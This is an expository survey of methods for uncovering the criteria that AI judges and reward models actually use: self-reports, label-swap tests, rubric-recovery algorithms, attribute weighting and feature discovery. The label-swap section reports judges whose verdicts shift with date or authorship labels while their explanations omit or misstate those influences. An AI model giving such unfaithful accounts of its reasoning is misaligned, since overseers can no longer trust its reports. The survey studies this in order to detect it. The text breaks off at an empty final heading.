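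Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by thinking of plausible causes rather than remembering how they chose. In one experiment, students read a job applicant's file and rated her, then estimated how facts such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed the effects from a short description of each fact. For ratings of intelligence, the students' estimates correlated at .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at .98. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the students' correlations ranged from −.31 to .14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the base models serve as the outsiders.

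By that standard, people sometimes have self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and those estimated from their choices was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 for films. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned more for accurate answers, but their correlations were lower by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

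The results are compatible because the tasks differed. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that everyone would accept as reasons for choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would miss, though they often guessed wrong about which ones those would be. AI judges may likewise report more accurately how much weight they give to sympathy than how much they give to length or position.

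### Labels that change the verdict

Researchers can look for influences that a judge doesn't report by changing a label and leaving the texts alone. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels such as "new (2025)" and "old (1950)" to pairs of texts, then swapped them. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B also almost never mentioned the dates on creative writing. On factual answers, they mentioned them in 46% and 57% of their explanations respectively, but the swap still shifted both models' choices by more than 30 points.

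Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a more elaborate version with five small open models, which had to say which of two summaries was "better overall" and why. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

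- Blind showed no labels.
- Truth labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program. In the paraphrase tests, the second label was false.
- Flip swapped the labels.
- Placebo attached credible badges that carried no information.
- Reveal-After showed the swapped labels, took a verdict, then gave the Truth labels and asked again.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the summary that Truth labelled as a language model's.

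| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges split almost evenly without labels, but most heavily favored one side when the summaries were labeled. A simple preference for language models doesn't explain the Flip column, because swapping the labels should then have moved the verdicts to the other summary, and it didn't. The labels seem to have affected the verdicts in some other way, which the experiment doesn't explain.

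Explanations changed even when verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The average change from Blind was 0.75 to 0.81, though some of this may be harmless rewording. A more specific measure, the share of explanations whose language leaned towards the label, was about 43% for Mistral and 25–35% for Llama, but at most 10% for the other three models.

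As a remedy, the researchers made judges collect evidence before stating a preference. Each judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that supported each note. It then scored both summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit, and added up the scores. In the Reveal-After condition, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76–85% of the time when the labels changed, while judges that collected evidence first did so 5–22% of the time. Judges that were told to consider the four criteria, but didn't have to fix their notes in advance, still changed their verdict 76–82% of the time.

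Much of this stability came from ties. With evidence first, the judges declared a tie in 82–94% of Blind comparisons, which was reasonable for paraphrases but would reveal little about a judge's criteria. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. The remedy has a bigger problem for studying vague directives, because it supplies four criteria and so replaces the judge's implicit rubric with an explicit one. For "caring", the researcher could instead let the judge decide which passages bear on how caring each reply is, and ask it to quote them.

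### When to believe the judge

A judge's self-report is good evidence of its criteria if the weights it states match the weights estimated from its choices, and match them better than an outsider's guess does. The outsider can be another model that sees the same directive and attribute list but none of the verdicts. The most informative attributes are those on which the judge departs from common sense, since an outsider will get the others right too. If a judge's reports pass this test on 30 attributes, there is some reason to trust its report on a similar attribute that is hard to measure. Accurate reports on tone would be only weak evidence that a report on position is accurate.

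Without that comparison, a self-report can only suggest hypotheses. Any criterion the judge names is worth adding to the list of attributes to measure. If it doesn't mention length, that is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, particularly if the question was open-ended. Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies of explanations usually test whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, while theirs tested whether it could report one when asked. Asking directly about length is therefore a fairer test, although the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's survey also answered a direct question wrongly.

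The imaginary caring judge reported that it penalises hedging and ignores length, but its choices rewarded both. Suppose another model, asked only what a judge of caring replies would reward, answers 85, 60, −10 and 5. These answers have a correlation of 0.55 with the judge's estimated weights, slightly better than the 0.51 for the judge's own answers. In that case, everything in the judge's report could have been guessed from the word "caring".

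The mismatch could still come from errors in the estimated weights. If, in its explanations, the judge keeps praising replies that "engage with her situation", and longer replies do more of that, the weight on length may reflect an attribute that nobody measured. The researcher can count how many details from the woman's message each reply addresses, add that count to the model, and see whether the weight on length shrinks. If it doesn't, the researcher can lengthen some replies without addressing more details and see whether the judge's decisions change.

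## Searching for a written rubric that reproduces the verdicts

Because a judge can describe its own criteria wrongly, several methods start from its verdicts instead. They search for a short text that, when given to a second model as instructions, makes that model return the same verdicts. The second model, called the reader, sees this text and the response pairs but not the original instruction. For example, suppose the judge was asked to pick the more caring reply. If a reader told to prefer replies that "name the feeling the person described" picks the same winners, that phrase is a candidate for what the judge took "caring" to mean.

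### From verdicts to principles

The approach goes back to *Inverse Constitutional AI* by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024). Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces preference labels. The inverse problem starts with the labels and looks for the principles:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

Here $c$ is a list of principles, $p_o$ is the set of original verdicts, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of verdicts that the reader $M$ returns when $c$ is in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets match. The cap $n$ on the number of principles matters because a list with a separate rule for every pair could reproduce all the verdicts without explaining any of them. Findeis and colleagues mostly used five principles.

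Nobody can search every possible text, so the algorithm proposes candidates and tests them:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one response pair at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". The researchers use two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produces both flattering and unflattering rules.
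2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a vector, and k-means clustering groups rules with similar meanings.
3. **Deduplicate.** The algorithm keeps one rule from each cluster, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** A model reads each pair alongside a batch of rules and answers, for each rule, whether it favours A, favours B or doesn't apply.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$.

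Steps 4 and 5 contribute most to the rubric's agreement with the verdicts. When Findeis and colleagues replaced them with a random choice of rules, agreement fell from 87% to 52% on one artificial dataset and from 66% to 41% on one made from human preferences. A model's guesses about why a response won are therefore of little use until someone checks them against the other verdicts.

The table shows how often the reader matched the original labels when asked only for the best output and when given the recovered principles. Each artificial dataset had 30 pairs built from three known rules. The arbitrary rules included preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry.

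| Labels to reproduce | Reader | No principles | Recovered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rules | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Prefer false, useless and rude answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
| Prefer true, helpful and polite answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| Human preferences (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same preferences, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

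The results on artificial data make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs they used to find them. For AlpacaEval, they used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them.

The fourth row is the closest to a study of an AI judge, and its result is the least impressive. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so it did slightly better without the principles. The same thing will happen with the caring judge. If a reader told only to "choose the more caring reply" matches 80% of its verdicts, a recovered rubric that matches 82% adds only two points. The reversed preferences leave more room for improvement, but even there the principles did worse than simply inverting GPT-4o's default choices, which would have matched 72.3% of the labels.

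The test is harder when the search uses pairs where "more caring" and "better" produced different winners. A reader that relies on general good taste will do badly on those pairs, so a rubric has to contain something specific to "caring" to succeed. It helps to rerun the judge first and drop verdicts that don't repeat.

On the ordinary AlpacaEval preferences, three of the six runs produced surprising principles that favoured verbose or redundant responses, such as "Select the response that includes redundant information". The annotators probably didn't think of their choices that way. One of the generating model's two prompts described the aim as finding bad samples, which encourages unflattering descriptions of whichever response won. The later steps show only that the rule predicts the labels, and "gives more detail" might have predicted them equally well. Findeis and colleagues note that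 a principle can fit the labels without having caused them, and that quite different lists of principles can fit equally well.

### A score for each trait

Step 4 produces a vote from every rule on every pair, so a researcher can study each rule separately without using the finished list. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for doing this. For each trait, such as confidence, verbosity or politeness, an AI annotator reads each pair and picks the response that shows more of it. The traits come from a fixed list or from Inverse Constitutional AI. The toolkit then compares these picks with the verdicts, using three measures.

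Relevance is the share of pairs on which the annotator picks one response for that trait. Cohen's kappa measures how far the picks agree with the verdicts beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The annotator sees the responses in random order, so the toolkit sets $p_e$ to 0.5, and kappa becomes $2p_o - 1$. Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance. It runs from −1, when the response with the trait always loses, to 1, when that response always wins.

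Suppose the annotator finds a difference in sympathy in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the caring judge picks the more sympathetic reply in 450 of them. Relevance is 0.6, kappa is 0.5 and strength is 0.30. Now suppose only 50 pairs differ in whether a reply mentions a crisis line, and the judge picks the reply that does in 48 of them. Kappa is 0.92, but strength is only about 0.05. A ranking by strength would put this trait near the bottom even though the judge almost always favors it when the replies differ, so kappa and relevance are worth reporting separately.

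*Feedback Forensics* compares an AI judge with people on 10,000 conversations from the MultiPref dataset. The strength of "is more verbose" was 0.38 for a GPT-4 Turbo judge, 0.37 for non-expert annotators and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. If one response had been more verbose in every pair, 0.38 would mean that the judge chose it 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo also had the highest strengths for structured formatting, formal language, and bold and italic text. The researchers suggest that AI judges may follow simpler heuristics than people do. The higher strengths could also just mean that the judge is more consistent, since random errors pull every strength towards zero. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, annotated the traits, and its understanding of "formal" may be closer to GPT-4 Turbo's than to people's.

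A trait's strength is easy to interpret, but it is calculated without accounting for the other traits. Separating the effect of length from that of headings, for example, requires fitting numerical weights for both together. A strength averaged across tasks can also hide differences between them. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, conciseness had a strength of 0.10 for professional emails and −0.12 for songwriting.

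### Training a model to write the rubric

Inverse Constitutional AI picks from a pool of candidates and never improves them. OpenAI's method ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes whole rubrics. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, used it to describe what reward models had learned from human preferences. They looked for the rubric that minimises

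$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability, according to the reward model, that the first response beats the second, and $q$ is the same probability according to a reader with the rubric in its prompt. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

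Measuring divergence treats close calls more sensibly than counting matches does. If the reward model gives the first response a 55% chance of winning and the reader gives it 45%, they pick different winners, but the divergence is only 0.02. If the reward model gives it 90% and the reader gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.15. Counting matches would count each case as one miss.

In each round of training, the writing model produces a batch of candidate rubrics, usually with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme. The reader applies each rubric to a training set, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the reader's preferences match the reward model's. A reinforcement learning update then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely. Finally, the system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writing model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

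Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one based on the preferences of Population A, a general group similar to ChatGPT's users, and the other on those of Population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A leading rubric for Population A ranked relevance and concrete deliverables first and accuracy fourth, describing deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for Population B ranked giving the exact answer at a proportionate length first and factual accuracy second. It penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email, and favoured refusals of under 60 words.

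The contrast is useful to a developer because a model trained to score well on the first reward model could become more agreeable and less accurate. It doesn't show that the two groups of people disagree, since they saw different prompts and responses. A researcher comparing two judges, or two instructions, can avoid this by using the same pairs for both.

In another test on Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in the raw data, which makes the pattern easier to put into words. The post doesn't say which labels were used to score each figure, so some of the gap could come from noisier test labels.

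ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse for mixed material such as sales reports and legal documents. They also don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric and training a model against the edited version would reliably remove the corresponding behaviour.

### What carries over to a prompted judge

ARGO studied reward models, but its objective needs only a probability for each pair. For a prompted judge, a researcher can take the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", average them over both display orders, and use the result as $p$. If the judge reasons before answering, the researcher can instead use the share of wins over several runs. Averaging should help, as the reward model's labels did, because no rubric can predict random changes in the verdicts.

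Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge interprets an instruction. The search therefore has to run on the control verdicts as well, to separate the criteria the judge uses for "caring" from the ones it uses by default.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts written rules directly from two AI judges that label text as harmful or harmless. For each verdict, another model proposes reasons on both sides. A tool called LIME estimates which words affected the verdict, and a checking model discards any reason those words don't support. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the explanation was roughly "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context". The method then merges similar reasons into general rules. Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, it ties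 each reason to words that seem to have influenced the judge.

The rules for one judge, Granite Guardian, matched 71–98% of its verdicts across seven datasets. The rules for the other, Llama Guard, matched 97% of its verdicts on the HarmBench benchmark but only 57% on OpenAI's moderation data. The high figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because HarmBench consists of harmful requests and a rule that always answered "harmful" would also do well there.

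### Cost, data and readability

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Alibaba and Ant Group, first released as Auto-Rubric, that improves its criteria without training any model. A model writes criteria for one pair. If a reader using those criteria picks the wrong winner, the model revises them, up to ten times. A selection step then keeps the criteria whose embeddings add most to the variety of the set. The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings.

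With these criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, up from 74.4% without them. With criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI, it scored 79.7%. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods were almost tied when Qwen3-8B used the criteria, at 84.6% and 84.5%, but the newer method led by 86.3% to 83.5% when Qwen3-32B used them. These figures measure whether a rubric helps a model find the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The experiments don't test whether a rubric can reproduce one judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

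| Method | Pairs used | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 65 for training | About $2 in model calls per run, at 2024 prices | Five one-line principles |
| Feedback Forensics | 10,000 in the MultiPref study | Annotator calls on every pair, each covering several traits | A strength score for each trait |
| ARGO | Far fewer than the reward model's training data | Up to 1,000 training steps, with many rubrics to test | A long rubric with notes on biases |
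| Auto-Rubric | 70 | Up to ten revisions per pair, no training | About 60 criteria under five headings |

Inverse Constitutional AI is the sensible place to start for the caring judge, because a run costs a few dollars and anyone can read the result. The researcher can then measure the most promising principles one at a time on a larger set of pairs. ARGO requires the equipment to train a language model, so it makes sense mainly for a judge whose verdicts will shape a major training run. The 65 or 70 pairs in the table are enough to find common criteria but will miss most of the rare ones, since a criterion that matters in 2% of pairs would turn up about once.

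### The reader interprets the rubric too

Suppose the search returns "select the reply that shows genuine empathy", and a reader using it reproduces 85% of the caring judge's verdicts. The researcher has learned very little, because the rubric replaces one vague term with another. The reader must still decide what counts as genuine empathy, and it may do so just as the judge decided what counts as caring, particularly if both are versions of the same model.

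Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the reader of a set of principles contributes to the verdict. They split the process into discovering the principles, deciding which response each principle favours, and combining those votes into a verdict. Across three datasets of human preferences and six models, they gave the same principles either to a language model, which read them and chose a winner, or to a program, which took a majority vote of the principles. The two picked the same winner only 73% of the time. The language model matched the human labels more often (64.5% versus 60.7%), so it was probably adding something the list didn't contain.

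Models also disagree about single principles. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a model and its own rerun. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore run-to-run noise, but around eight percentage points seem to come from interpreting the same words differently.

Optimising a rubric for agreement can make this problem worse. ARGO's early rubrics for Population B contained strict rules, such as a cap on the overall score for any response with an invented citation. Later ones gave each category a percentage weight. The most accurate ones, from the last stage of training, specified less of the decision, because they dropped most of the rules and weights and left the reader to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues describe this as a simplification that generalises better,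 and they may well be right.

The usual reply is to write narrow principles that are easy to check. "Names the feeling the person described" leaves less to interpret than "shows genuine empathy", and a program can check a word limit. Clifford and colleagues tested a version of this by discarding weak principles early and having a model rewrite borderline ones, using examples where those principles had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, and the gap in accuracy shrank to about one point. But different models still agreed only 73% of the time on which response a principle favoured, which was no significant improvement.

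A drawback of narrow principles is that many of them apply to hardly any pairs. The rubric also needs a rule for settling conflicts between principles. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, reasoning models received the result on each criterion and an explicit rule for combining them, including an instruction to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted. They broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 such cases. Reading real responses was much harder. Where four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases under an explicit rule. It is safer to have the model check one principle at a time and let a program combine the answers.

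An accurate rubric can look wrong if the model applying it makes mistakes, even when it checks only one criterion at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models on detailed rubrics for research and coding tasks and found substantial noise, which majority voting reduced with diminishing returns. Small models are far worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 493 pairs in which one response was written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs.

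It is better to test a written rubric on models from several developers than on one model. Findeis and colleagues took the best set of principles that GPT-4o had found for the reversed AlpacaEval preferences and gave it to two Claude 3 models. With these principles, GPT-4o matched 70% of the labels. The Claude models matched about 59%, up from 24% and 37% without them. So most of the information was in the text, but some of it depended on the model reading it.

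A researcher can run the same comparison on each principle by having each reader apply it twice to the same pairs. If the readers agree with each other about as often as they agree with themselves across the two runs, the wording means much the same to all of them. If they agree less often, the principle needs rewriting or splitting. Language models trained on similar text may still share a reading that people would find odd, so it is worth having two or three people also apply the principles that pass to a hundred pairs.

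## Estimating how much each attribute counts

A language model that applies a written rubric still has to weigh the criteria against each other, and nobody can see how it does so. Preference decomposition uses a logistic formula to weigh them instead. For each pair of responses, an annotator, usually a language model, records which response has more of each attribute. The researcher then fits the formula to the judge's verdicts to get a weight for each attribute.

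The simplest record is +1 if reply A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. Suppose the fit gives the caring judge weights of 1.2 for acknowledging feelings, 0.3 for concrete steps and 0.6 for length. (The earlier example counted length in hundreds of words and included hedging, so its weights aren't comparable.) In the pair about the brother who won't answer his sister's calls, reply A acknowledges feelings, while B is longer and has more steps. The log-odds of A, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's, are

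$$1.2 - 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.3, \qquad P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3}} \approx 0.57$$

If two replies differed only in length, the same formula would give the longer one a 65% chance.

To see what the word "caring" added, the researcher fits the verdicts from the control directive on the same pairs:

| Attribute | "More caring" | "Better" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging feelings | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
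| Concrete steps | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Length | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under "better", A's log-odds of winning are −0.1, which is a 47.5% chance, compared with 57.4% under "more caring". The word "caring" raised A's chance by about ten percentage points, mostly because the judge gave more weight to feelings. The judge rewards length under "more caring", but it does the same under "better".

It is better to fit both sets of verdicts together than to subtract one table from the other, because a joint fit gives each difference its own margin of error:

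$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + \sum_k (w_k + c\,\delta_k)\,d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the recorded difference on attribute $k$, $b$ is the judge's preference for whichever reply it sees first, and $c$ is 1 for "caring" and 0 for the control. Each $\delta_k$ is how much the word "caring" changes the weight on attribute $k$. In the example, the weight on feelings grows by a third while the weight on steps shrinks, so greater consistency alone can't explain the change.

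As in the HealthBench test, the default can persist even when the instruction names a criterion. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Qwen3 judges of several sizes given an explicit criterion were consistently less accurate when the criterion went against the crowd's usual preference.

### Recording the differences

Scoring many attributes in one call makes a halo effect more likely, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, since attributes can go together in the texts themselves. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, AI judges' scores for different traits of an essay had raw correlations of .48 to .79, largely because good writers tend to be good at several things. After the researchers controlled for each essay's overall quality, the average correlation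 was .26.

Recording only which reply has more of an attribute also loses the size of the difference. A reply that is ten words longer counts the same as one that is 300 words longer. A program can measure length by counting words. To measure an attribute like warmth, *From Weights to Words* (2026) runs about 30 comparisons per option, shows each pair in both orders, and discards inconsistent answers. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which scores every option so that the difference between two options' scores predicts which option wins. Asking a language model directly for a score from 0 to 5 takes about a thirtieth of the calls, but the model tends to use the scale differently from one option to the next.

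### What judges notice and what they reward

Two judges can choose different winners because they assess the responses' attributes differently, or because they assess them the same way but give them different weight. Cao and colleagues call these perception and prioritisation, and try to separate them in their September 2026 study, JudgeProfile. They used 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge compared the responses on each of the 87 attributes separately, in both display orders, which took 182.7 million calls. An attribute comparison counted only if the judge named the same response in both orders.

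When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which response had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Both averages leave out two small Qwen models that chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues call this pattern hidden consensus, and they found something similar in seven people. On 21 disputed pairs, the people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time, although the researchers had hand-picked the pairs and the two or three attributes for each.

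Judges agree least on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges that picked different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness and 89.2% on hallucination, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, 68.4% on the quality of the strategy and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where coin flips would give 50%. Agreement averaged 76.8% across the quarter of attributes with the largest weights and 87.1% across the quarter with the smallest.

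The agreement between judges on attributes also depends on discarding inconsistent answers. When two judges disagreed about the winner, both had a usable reading for only 22% of attributes. On matched pairs, with a single reading of each attribute and no filter, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time, almost the same as the 76.7% for overall verdicts. The study is good evidence that judges read clear differences the same way, but much weaker evidence about subtle differences, which may well be most of what separates two decent replies.

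To study how each judge prioritised attributes, Cao and colleagues fitted 87 weights to its verdicts. The weights predicted about 82% of verdicts on pairs outside the fit. Each judge's weights were highly reproducible, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Estimation error can't explain that gap, because the fitted weights correlated at 0.94 when the researchers simulated 19 judges with identical weights. Differences in how the judges perceived the attributes don't explain it either. Refitting every judge on the majority view of each attribute still gave a correlation of 0.58 and an accuracy of 82%.

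With those shared readings, every judge had positive weights on correctness and strategy. But Gemma 4 31B had a larger weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma 3 27B had a larger weight on empathy than on correctness.

The researchers also looked at cases where two judges shared at least 20 usable attribute readings and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. They may have had different priorities, but the disagreement could also come from noise, attributes that neither judge read consistently, or differences of degree that "more" or "less" doesn't record. When the researchers required 40 shared readings, the figure fell to 7.5%, though the stricter rule also selects different pairs.

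Replacing a judge's attribute readings with another judge's lowered the accuracy of its fit from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing its weights instead lowered it to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues point out that the two replacements differ in size and kind, so the drops can't show whether readings matter more than weights. They also caution that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation", so a judge with a large weight on empathy need not estimate empathy at any point before it chooses.

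The weights were reproducible partly because the researchers had so many pairs. When they fitted each dataset separately, the weights from two halves of the data correlated at 0.78 in the best case, but at only about 0.2 in the two smallest datasets, which had 617 and 807 pairs. With 600 pairs, it is better to fit far fewer than 87 attributes.

### Replacing the weights

If a judge reads the attributes of replies accurately but weights them badly, a developer can keep its readings and change the weights. Cao and colleagues tried this by fitting new weights to each dataset's labels, which recorded human preferences, another AI's preferences or a benchmark's answers. The judges' average agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 improved.

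The gain on the RM-Bench dataset was 29 points. In the version the researchers used, the correct response was always plain and the wrong one always elaborate, so preferring plain responses was enough to score well. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

The researchers also compared reweighting with fine-tuning the judge on the same labels, and with rubric prompting, in which they listed the six attributes with the largest weights as criteria in the prompt. The table gives four judges' percentage agreement with the labels. "Few labels" means 256 per dataset, and "all labels" means 35,156 in total. The results in the last two columns also use all the labels, but only six attributes.

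| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, few labels | Reweighted, few labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels | Rubric prompt, six attributes | Reweighted, six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
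| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 70.7 |

Reweighting did better with few labels, probably because it had only the weights to learn. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges. Fine-tuning can change how a judge reads the replies and can learn combinations of attributes that a weighted sum can't express.

The rubric results matter more to someone who wants to use a recovered list of criteria, because naming a criterion doesn't set its weight. On Qwen3.5 4B, the rubric prompt raised accuracy by three points but moved the judge's fitted weights further from the target weights. On all four judges, the original attribute readings also predicted the verdicts less well, by about three points, once the rubric was in the prompt. The judges may have begun to read the attributes differently or combine them less regularly, but the experiment doesn't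 distinguish between these explanations.

### Finding attributes nobody listed

A regression can only give weight to the attributes on its list. JudgeProfile's 87 attributes include warmth, hedging and politeness, but none covers referring someone to a professional, which is one of the ways the two replies to the sister differ. Movva and colleagues drew their attributes from the responses themselves.

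An embedding model first turns each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting B's numbers from A's captures how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. The researchers also tried 128 features. That uncovered more distinct concepts, but a larger share of the features were redundant or hard to describe, and predictions didn't improve.

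To name each feature, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five pairs with high values on that feature and ask it to describe what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with new examples until they have five candidate descriptions. For each description, a smaller model that is given only the description reads 300 other pairs and picks the response that fits it better. The correlation between these picks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. They keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

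In an average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features survived with the autoencoder, compared with about five when the researchers replaced it with principal components, a standard way of compressing data. Average fidelity with the autoencoder was still only 0.33. A description is a rough label, and the researchers recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on it.

The last step is a separate regression for each feature:

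$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the winner among pairs with the same difference in length. It isn't yet a weight in the sense of the caring example, because the regression doesn't hold the other features fixed. To get a weight, the researcher has to put all the surviving features into a single regression.

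Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets of preferences. They measured how well it predicted preferences by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766, so a handful of readable features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. That share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies.

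On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped responses on Reddit but hurt them in HH-RLHF.

There is some evidence that the features correspond to reasons people would recognise. Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset had explained some of their choices, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The refusal feature also helped repair data. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where it was strongest, a reward model trained on the result got 46.2% of a benchmark's safety questions right, up from 8.9%, with no loss elsewhere.

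The method found more specific attributes than Inverse Constitutional AI did. Across five datasets, 43 of its 50 top attributes (ten per dataset) significantly predicted the winner after controlling for length and its other attributes, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. On Chatbot Arena, Inverse Constitutional AI missed both the refusals and the formatting. It tended to find broader principles, but some of these still helped predict the winner when both sets were included in one regression, so it is worth running both methods.

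### Using the method on an AI judge

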